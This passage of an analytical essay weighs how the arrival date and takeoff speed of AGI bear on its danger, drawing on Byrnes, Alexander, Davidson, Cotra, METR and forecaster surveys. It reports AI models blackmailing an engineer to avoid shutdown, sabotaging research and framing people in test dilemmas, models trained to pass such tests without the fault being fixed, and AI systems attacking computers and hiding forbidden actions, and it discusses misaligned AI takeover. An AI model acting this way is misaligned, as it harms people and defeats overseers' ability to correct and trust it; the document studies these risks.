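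He also expected developers to combine the methods. Commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argued that an early, weak version of a brain-like system would perform better if it included a language model or if a large amount of imitation were added to its training, and that companies would want those results as soon as possible. Byrnes replied that if someone installed a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would understand less than before, because an intelligent person who hears something confusing asks what it means. Greenblatt did not think that imitation in language models was so crude, since a model that trains on random computer code gets better at many unrelated tasks.

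Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument about what companies would do, since they already own large models and would have no reason to discard them. But a combined system would not necessarily have the motives of the language model inside it. If reinforcement learning determined what the system pursued, the language model might supply only knowledge, including knowledge of how to seem trustworthy. Combining the methods would bring r₂ closer to r₁ only if the part trained on human text still shaped what the system pursued.

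Another reader of the post pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself, so the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements. If so, engineers might find a few of them first, which would give safety researchers a weak version to study. A third reader was less sure, because engineers who copy a finished machine need not add its parts in the order people invented them, and a machine such as a steam engine may not run at all with one essential part missing.

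Given these disagreements, both kinds of AI remain plausible. Greenblatt has estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65 percent chance that language models will be the main route to it. His estimate includes language models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Byrnes would say are already losing what made them safe.

### The case that present methods are the danger

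Yudkowsky and Soares's claim covers only superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, so it applies for as long as engineers keep growing systems they don't understand, which might be five years or fifty. In the formula's terms, they put r₁ close to 100 percent and leave r₂ open. A later date could then lower the danger by giving engineers time to replace those techniques.

The size of any reduction depends on how broadly one reads "anything like". Brain-like AGI would also be a form of machine learning, and its designers might understand its trained weights no better than they understand a language model's. If the phrase covers all such systems, the claim extends to Byrnes's new paradigm and perhaps to most plausible arrival dates.

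Yet Byrnes thinks alignment would be somewhat easier than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to human evolution, which affected people's desires indirectly. Evolution produced innate drives such as hunger, which then shaped what each person came to want during their life. Byrnes expects the programmers of brain-like AGI to write the innate drives themselves, in the reward function. They would still have to know what to write, but they would influence the AI's desires one step more directly than evolution influenced ours.

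Other researchers think a different design would be better in general. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) describes two prominent critics of language models. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, but will not be language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun has proposed systems that would predict the results of their actions and choose the action that best met objectives written by their designers, including guardrails against harm. This fits his view that an AI will not want to preserve itself unless someone gives it that desire. If he is right, r₂ is lower than r₁, and moving away from language models would make AI safer as well as more capable.

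Byrnes imagines a broadly similar machine, one that plans with a model of the world and judges its plans by built-in drives, but he comes to the opposite conclusion. He thinks a very capable planner would find some disastrous way to satisfy any objective that people now know how to write. Staying switched on would also help it achieve most objectives, even if nobody built in a desire for it. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, researchers who are trying to replace language models often describe their work in reassuring words such as "controllability" and "robustness". Byrnes considers them sincere but mistaken, and thinks their work is the most dangerous of all. The two men agree that a new method is coming and that designers will write its objectives, but they disagree about whether anyone can write good ones.

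### How well the alignment of current models carries over

Evidence from current models bears mainly on r₁. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior in Anthropic's Claude models and tried to remove it. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model had to act on its own, using software tools. They concluded that in this unfamiliar position the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in science fiction might. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model had therefore learned about treachery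 as well as kindness from human text.

The team then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
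| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice was very unlike the test, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on it still worked as well as about 28 times as much training on cases like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues left out this step.

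The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of tests. By contrast, Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. A good score can therefore mean that developers have trained a model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

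In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning wears away what a model has learned from human text. It is weak evidence about his main worry, a system that gets most of its abilities from rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on text in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They gave two models identical alignment training, and the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

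Lindsey (2026), the head of another line of research at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging account that December in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Problems were also becoming harder to notice. Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

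The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey describes how training has usually worked in practice. Together they suggest that r₁ is not negligible, but that developers can lower it if they find the right training and can tell when it has worked.

How far these findings apply to AGI depends on how long developers keep using the current method. The most successful techniques in these experiments train a model on more text, and the model takes on the character it finds there. A system of the kind Byrnes describes would learn only from the same stories that people like to write about admirable AIs. The finding that developers can train away a symptom without removing its cause probably applies to any system that learns from examples. But the figures in the table come from language models,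 and they might not apply even to a future language model if it learned mostly from rewards and kept learning after its release.

### How far away a new method would be

People who think that AGI needs a new paradigm often conclude that it must be far away. Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. He compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree. All of today's chatbots descend from the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Modern deep learning, from about 2010, is an older ancestor, and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, is older still. An estimate of when a new method will arrive depends on how far back its branch begins. Alexander thinks that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning.

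He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, one formula that fits his estimates is

**Chance of another within t years = t / (t + T)**

Nine years after the transformer, this reasoning gives a 25 percent chance of an equally big advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which was then sixteen years old, the chance is 25 percent within a little over five years and 50 percent within sixteen. So even someone who is sure that language models are a dead end should, by the same reasoning, give about a 25 percent chance that the missing method arrives by around 2030.

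The same formula allows for very long waits. It gives a 25 percent chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48. The estimate also depends heavily on which past advance is used for comparison. If AGI needed an idea as basic as the multi-layer perceptron, the median wait would be 59 years, until about 2085. The formula also assumes that the next big advance will lead to AGI, although AGI might need two or three.

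Alexander thinks his figures are too cautious, if anything, because there are many more AI researchers than there used to be and AI is starting to help them. He does not expect a long delay between the invention and its use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building computing power, which they now have. He also thinks companies ignore new paradigms mainly because the old one still works. If language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then continue at its old speed.

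One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued instead that people expect AGI soon only because language models have succeeded, so if those models fail, people should go back to expecting it late. The reader added that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's method. Another reader answered that computing power is now cheap enough for many more people to experiment. A training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. That reader put the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20 percent even if current progress stalled. The first reader still doubted that one lifetime was the right comparison, since evolution needed vastly more trial and error to produce the brain.

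The need for a new method is therefore a reason to expect AGI somewhat later, but it doesn't rule out an early date. If Alexander is right about the timing and Byrnes about the danger, an unfamiliar kind of AI could arrive in the early 2030s, after most safety researchers had spent years studying something else. The two good reasons to be less afraid of a late arrival are that people would have more time to prepare and more experience with the system, and neither would apply in this case.

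Policy could also affect which method comes first. A government limit on the size of training runs would slow down language models but hardly hinder researchers who test new ideas in small runs. It would also give companies that could no longer make their language models bigger more reason to look for an alternative. LeCun might welcome that result, but Byrnes would not, because he thinks such small experiments are the most likely route to the AI he fears most.

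## How the speed of progress after arrival links danger to the date

Two people who both expect AGI in 2028 can disagree about what the world will be like in 2030. One may expect AI to be far ahead of every human expert and designing machines that nobody understands, while the other expects better software and slightly faster economic growth. They disagree about takeoff speed, which affects the danger because it determines how long people have to react once AI is powerful. Takeoff speed may also depend on the arrival date, but researchers disagree about how. OpenAI once argued that an early arrival would make takeoff slower, while MacAskill and Taylor expect AI to improve less abruptly if it arrives late. Byrnes expects extremely sudden progress from a method that nobody has found yet.

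### Two meanings of takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time between AGI and superintelligence. Other researchers measure it by how quickly AI changes the physical world, using economic output or progress in fields such as batteries and robotics. Takeoff can be fast in the first sense and slow in the second. A superintelligence might exist for years while most factories run as before, because companies are slow to adopt it or governments restrict its use.

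Tom Davidson built a detailed model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy in 2023. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. But he thought companies would need about ten years to go from using aligned AI for 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, because firms take time to reorganise, workers resist losing their jobs, and most people would hesitate to let an AI run the government.

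None of this would hold back a misaligned AI that could take power, because it would not need anyone's permission. Davidson therefore expected the effects of misaligned AI to grow more suddenly than its abilities. This means that takeoff speed in the second sense depends partly on whether the AI is dangerous, as well as affecting the danger.

### Why a faster takeoff would be more dangerous

In a slow takeoff, people live for years with AI that is powerful but not yet able to overpower them. They see it fail in ways they can survive, and legislators, who usually act after something has gone wrong, have time to respond. If AI went from a useful assistant to a superintelligence in three months, a law that took a year to pass would come too late. There might be little economic warning either. Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added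 $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which he equated with automating about 6 percent of cognitive work.

A fast takeoff would also give developers less time to correct mistakes. Suppose they need six months to find a serious alignment fault, correct it and check the result. They could do this ten times in a five-year takeoff, each time with a more capable system, but they would not finish once in a three-month takeoff. Sudden jumps in ability would make matters worse, since tests on one model would reveal less about the next. But takeoff can be fast without any jump. Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if AI improved smoothly.

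A fast takeoff also makes a small lead matter more. If AI produced a hundred years of technological progress in one year, a country six months ahead of its rivals would have weapons fifty years more advanced than theirs. If AI only doubled the usual pace, the same lead would put its weapons one year ahead. Whoever is ahead in a fast takeoff, whether a government, a company or a misaligned AI, is therefore more likely to be able to overpower everyone else. A slow takeoff has a different danger, because it gives more groups time to build powerful systems, and some of those groups may be careless.

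If a fast takeoff is more dangerous overall, the arrival date affects the risk by changing the chance of one. Let s(t) be the probability that takeoff is fast if AGI arrives in year t. Then

**Risk if AGI arrives in year t = s(t) × risk in a fast takeoff + (1 − s(t)) × risk in a slow takeoff**

Suppose the risk is 30 percent in a fast takeoff and 10 percent in a slow one. If waiting twenty years lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 80 to 40 percent, the risk falls from 26 to 18 percent. If waiting instead raises that chance from 40 to 80 percent, the risk rises from 18 to 26 percent. The effect of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether s(t) rises or falls over time.

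### OpenAI's case for arriving early

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the company's plans for AGI. He wrote that AGI might come soon or late, and that takeoff might be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI, he said, thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. He also thought an early arrival would make a slow takeoff more likely, partly because developers would find it easier to coordinate and partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

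A compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power that could make AI improve suddenly once developers get a new method or permission to proceed. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, equipment that costs $7 trillion today would cost about $27 billion in twenty years, which a single large company could afford. If researchers discovered how to build AGI only then, a company could immediately train a far larger version or run an enormous number of copies. If they discovered it while computing power was still scarce, each big improvement would have to wait for factories to make more chips.

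*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) sets out the argument at greater length. Neither author worked at OpenAI or was fully convinced, but they wanted to state the case well enough for Altman to recognise it as his own. They accepted that a late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, so their argument for an early arrival depends on the claim that a slow takeoff becomes less likely as time passes.

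Hadshar and Lintz gave computing power as one reason, and their other reasons concerned the companies. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most said they took the risk from AI seriously. They also needed so much computing power that they were easy to identify. Hadshar and Lintz thought such a group might agree to slow down at a critical moment, and that a larger and more varied group would find this harder.

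An early arrival still leaves less time to prepare, so the argument also requires time during takeoff to be more valuable than time before it. During takeoff, researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, regulators know what they are regulating, and the public can get used to AI. If hurrying removes x years before takeoff and adds y years during it, and a year during takeoff is k times as valuable as a year before it, hurrying is worthwhile when k × y is greater than x. One reader guessed that hurrying would trade about six months now for three months later, which would be worthwhile if the later time was more than twice as valuable. Another thought it was ten times as valuable. Bostrom's idea of a "safety windfall" likewise depends on researchers learning fastest once they have the real system.

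Other readers doubted that the exchange was possible. One wrote that a company can choose to hurry, but takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. If the technology allows a fast takeoff anyway, the company gives up time now and gets none back. Another reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is only "tricky", and hurrying raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. On average, hurrying raises the chance from 3 to 25 percent, but that gain comes from the assumed jump from 5 to 50, for which the reader offered no evidence.

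An overhang builds up when one part of AI development stops and another continues, as it would if governments capped the size of training runs while factories went on making better chips. Delay alone does not create one. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then went back to work, takeoff would be just as fast as it would have been without the delay. OpenAI's argument is therefore stronger against a pause that limits only training runs than against one that also limits chip production.

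### How much computing power is spare

Some critics of Altman's statement thought that a very early arrival would leave the largest overhang. In 2023 companies were using a small share of the world's chips to train AI and could still increase their spending many times over. If a small improvement in algorithms had produced AGI that year, they could have scaled it up at once by buying or borrowing more chips. Davidson's model supports this objection, because moving more of the world's existing chips into training was central to his scenarios where takeoff lasted less than a year.

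The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The world's total computing power grows over time, which favours an early arrival, but the share that AI companies are not yet using shrinks as they expand, which favours a later one. The overhang might therefore be smallest in between, once companies are using most of the suitable chips and can grow only as fast as factories make new ones.

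OpenAI's later behaviour was hard to reconcile with its argument. In early 2024, news reports said that Altman hoped to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production, and in 2025 the company arranged deals for up to $1.5 trillion of computing power. Critics pointed out that a company worried about spare chips would not try to get many more made. Altman's defenders replied that chips are dangerous when they sit idle. If developers use each new data centre for AI as soon as it opens, progress stays gradual and they find problems before the next one opens. The new chips are also specialised for networks like today's, so a very different kind of AI might not run well on them.

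This defence works better if AGI comes from gradual improvements to current methods. If it comes from a new algorithm that runs on the same chips, busy chips are almost as dangerous as idle ones, because their owners can switch them to the new system. The build-out has also weakened the original case for hurrying. Altman assumed that an early arrival would avoid a large stock of computing power, but the industry has built much of that stock within a few years. If AGI arrived in 2028, computing power would not be scarce by the standards of 2023, though there would probably be far more of it in 2048.

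The argument about coordination has also become weaker over time. China has serious competitors at or near the frontier, and people who want the leading companies to slow down are now worried about how short the American lead is. Hadshar and Lintz correctly expected coordination to become harder with time, but there is less reason to hurry now because much of the advantage they hoped to use is already gone.

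### When difficulty determines both the date and the speed

Davidson's model gives a reason to expect the opposite pattern, in which AGI that arrives early takes off fast. He measured progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the model, takeoff begins when AI could profitably do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and ends when it could do all of them. Reaching the end takes more effective compute than reaching the beginning, and Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times more. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, then

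**Length of takeoff in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

Davidson expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff and thought it might grow a hundredfold. If the gap were 10,000-fold, takeoff would last 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. He expected such fast growth partly because companies would spend more once they saw how valuable AI was, and partly because AI would do some of the research. In his simulations, that automation made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

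Nobody knows how large the gap in training computation is between AI that can do a fifth of the world's office work and AI that can do all of it. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and Davidson calculated that an AI model three times larger would need about ten times as much training computation. If chimpanzees could not do even a fifth of human work, the gap might therefore be small. But AI has strengths that brains lack, such as a vast memory and constant attention. These might let it do a fifth of office work long before it could do the rest, in which case the gap would be large.

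Davidson's results also depend on how much computation AGI would require with 2020 algorithms. His median estimate was 10³⁶ operations, but he also gave results for a median of 10³¹, which is 100,000 times less. All his figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff lasts less than | If AGI needs about 10³⁶ operations | If AGI needs about 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
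| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI requires less computation, it arrives sooner, because companies can afford enough computation sooner. Takeoff is also faster, because an AGI that is easy to build can't be much harder to build than the weaker AI before it. If improvement is hard, AGI arrives late and takeoff is slow. Davidson found it difficult to make takeoff last more than ten years in the model unless AGI required at least 10³⁸ operations.

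Kokotajlo entered his own estimates into the model: a much lower requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ operations, a gap of only 100, and a better return on software research. The model then projected that AI would do 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, with runaway progress by the middle of 2028. So someone who agrees with Kokotajlo that AGI will arrive early because it is easy to build also has a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

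The relationship reverses if we hold the difficulty of AGI fixed and change only the gap. A larger gap means moderately useful AI comes earlier, attracts investment and helps with research, so AGI comes earlier too. When Davidson tried this, a smaller gap shortened takeoff by two years and delayed AGI by about three. For example, if a five-year takeoff would have begun in 2032 and produced AGI in 2037, the shorter takeoff would begin in 2037 and produce AGI in 2040. In this comparison, an early arrival goes with a slow takeoff, as OpenAI hoped.

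Whether an early arrival is evidence of a fast or slow takeoff depends on what we were unsure about. If we were mainly unsure how hard AGI was to build, an early arrival is evidence that it was easy and that takeoff will be fast. If we knew the difficulty but not the gap, an early arrival is evidence of a slow takeoff. Neither case shows that a company can slow takeoff by hurrying, because hurrying doesn't change how hard the problem is. To argue that hurrying would slow takeoff, OpenAI needs its separate argument about spare computing power.

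Davidson described his probabilities as not robust, and the model leaves out limits on data and energy. One critic objected that the model relies on theories of economic growth with little evidence behind them. Davidson answered that the alternatives were worse, because extending past trends would miss the effect of much larger research budgets and of AI that does research. The model is probably more useful for seeing how difficulty connects the two dates than for predicting the length of takeoff.

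### Whether the disagreement is still about dates

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has argued that most disagreement about AI risk is still about when a milestone will arrive, but the milestone now comes after AGI. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was twenty years or more than a century away. Now many people who do not fear a catastrophe expect AGI within ten years or think it is already here. Cotra suspects that they also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

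To compare views, she imagines that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as materials, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. She then asks how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace these fields would make each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months while little changed outside the data centres. Within months or even days after that, it would develop technologies that would have taken people centuries to invent. People who expect a "slow" takeoff think AI must first automate the factories and power stations it depends on, but they still expect an unrecognisable world within a few years. Sceptics think science would speed up modestly or merely avoid slowing down.

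Cotra thinks estimates of how fast progress will be after AGI arrives explain much of the disagreement over whether the first country to build it could dominate the others, whether misaligned AI could wipe people out, and whether anyone should slow down. Forecasts offer some support for her view. A group of forecasters who were worried about AI gave a median date of 2045 for a late stage of AI's rise, and a group who were not worried gave 2450. Cotra also notes that people who expect AGI soonest often mean a milder kind of AGI.

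If she is right, claims about whether AGI is dangerous are harder to separate from claims about timing than they seem. Someone who says AGI would be dangerous may be assuming that a much more powerful system would follow within months, while someone who denies this may be assuming that no such system would follow for centuries. The claim about danger would then include a claim about when the more powerful system would arrive.

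Suppose everyone learned that AGI could not arrive before 2200. People who expect a fast takeoff would now expect AGI to transform the world in about 2201, and sceptics would still expect ordinary progress to continue long after AGI arrived. The dates would have moved by more than 170 years, but the two groups would disagree as much as before, so their disagreement is about how long the transformation would take after AGI arrives. That depends on what AGI can do, which makes their claims about this interval danger claims, even though they express them in years.

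Many people who agreed about takeoff speed would still disagree about the danger. Two people might both expect AI to compress a century of science into a year but disagree about whether its developers would have aligned it. Kurzweil expects rapid change and enormous benefits, and LeCun's case for safety is about an AI's drives, whatever its speed. Carlsmith's premise about alignment would also remain uncertain. Agreement about speed would matter most to sceptics who think that AI would be too limited to do much harm.

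Cotra's argument therefore shows that a claim about AGI's danger is incomplete if it leaves out what happens after AGI arrives, but it does not make the danger depend on the arrival date. "AGI would probably cause a catastrophe" could mean that AGI itself would cause it, or that AGI would soon build a superintelligence that did. Someone who rejects only the claim that AGI would soon build a superintelligence might agree completely about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. How many unworried people hold that view is an empirical question, and Cotra offers her answer as a suspicion.

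### What METR measured in 2026

Some evidence about speed comes from METR's time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the earlier pace and about tenfold at the newer one.

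However, each doubling of the horizon does not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks are also the hardest to measure. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

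METR's time horizon is based mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and AI is weaker at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Performance in real jobs may also lag behind the horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If choosing what to study matters more to AI research than carrying out well-defined tasks, takeoff could be slower than the benchmark suggests.

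A second measure improved even more abruptly. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models that were tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

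This may be a small overhang. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. If so, the fast decline should end once the company has caught up. Broader indexes of capability show no similar break in the trend. According to the Swedish outlet Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026), METR suggested in December, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

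Neither measure shows what a model is trying to do. An aligned model and a misaligned one that completed the same tasks would have the same time horizon. Pretraining loss is even less informative about a model's aims because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The measurements bear on danger only through the amount of time available for safety work. Even a 90-day wait between models, the longer of Amodei's suggestions, is shorter than the time the time horizon takes to double at the latest pace.

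More direct evidence about takeoff comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

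Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so effective labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Cotra raised this to about tenfold because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelvefold. Cotra wrote that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

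The speed-up may have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The more likely cause then was reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Such a one-time gain would bring AGI closer without making progress accelerate further.

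Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. If the first doubling of ability took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten doublings would take just under two years, compared with ten years at a constant rate of one doubling a year.

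Whether the steps get shorter depends on how much research labour a better AI supplies, how much that labour can achieve without more computing power for experiments, and how much harder each new advance is to find. Davidson became much more confident about the first factor after reading METR's findings. A doubling of speed without extra growth in computing power is also evidence against the view of economists who thought more labour would make little difference. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and he thinks either outcome is possible.

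Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he does not think people could cope with that. At three times the speed, developers would make six years of progress in two. Legislators would still have only two years to respond, but alignment researchers could do more than two years' worth of work in that time if AI sped up their research too. If it sped up their work as much as developers' work, they would not fall behind the models they study. They probably would fall behind if AI remained better at tasks with checkable answers than at judgment, because developers can measure a model's capabilities much more easily than they can tell whether it has the right goals.

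## What forecasters' numbers show

If people think AI is more dangerous the sooner it arrives, those who expect it early should tend to give higher estimates of the danger, and those who change their minds about the date should also revise those estimates. Researchers have collected enough forecasts to look for both patterns. The forecasts are evidence of what people believe and how they connect their beliefs, more than of how dangerous AI is.

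### Two groups who agree that powerful AI is coming

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven who were worried about AI were experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

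The concerned and sceptical forecasters hardly persuaded each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

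Disagreement about arrival doesn't seem to explain the gap in risk estimates either. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The two groups gave similar chances that it would exist by 2100, with a median of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned participants. Dividing each group's risk by its chance of arrival gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned group, a more than hundredfold difference. If the sceptics adopted the other group's figure for arrival, their estimate of the risk by 2100 would still round to 0.12 percent.

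One weakness of the comparison is that "by 2100" covers 77 years. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2095 could both give a 90 percent chance of its arriving by 2100, but the second forecast leaves only five years for a catastrophe before the deadline. The two groups did disagree about the pace of change within the century. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. Every concerned participant gave a higher estimate than any sceptic.

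The definition of catastrophe may also matter. The study counted only human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. One reader of the institute's summary thought this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI. The study would not count a complete AI takeover that left a few billion people alive in a booming economy. As a check, the institute also asked for the chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The two groups still differed greatly, with the sceptics' median rising to 1 percent and the concerned group's to 32 percent.

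### A milestone on which the groups are four centuries apart

The institute also asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The gap between the medians lends some support to Cotra's view, in Planned Obsolescence, that most disagreement about the risk is still about timing.

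These answers make the dispute about danger look much more like a dispute about dates. A sceptic who doesn't expect AI to have that much power until 2450 could give a tiny risk of human extinction before 2100 without thinking that such an AI would be safe. One sceptic said in a call that the risk would look very different over the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. This person thought superintelligence would take a long time to arrive, longer to become misaligned, and longer again to kill everyone.

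But powerful AI is a level of ability, whereas displacement is something that AI does, or that people let it do. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the sceptics why they expected such a long gap between the two, and some of their reasons were about ability. A system that could do 95 percent of cognitive work might still need people for many important tasks, as self-driving cars have needed them. Robots might take much longer to master the physical world than computers take to master intellectual work. AI might also run out of useful data to learn from.

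The sceptics' other reasons concerned how people would use AI and how it would behave. They gave a 20 percent chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but nobody would use it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave this 4 percent. The sceptics also thought it more likely that AI would remain a tool, or that people and other AI systems would keep it under adequate control. Someone who expects AI to stay under control for centuries will name a late date for displacement because they think AI is safe. So the sceptics' date of 2450 doesn't by itself show that they think AI is safe because it is far away. The study did not measure how much each reason contributed.

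A general outlook may also have produced both answers. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Someone who generally expects slow change will give late dates and low risks, so the two answers will go together even if learning that one was wrong would not lead that person to change the other.

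### What happens over a thousand years

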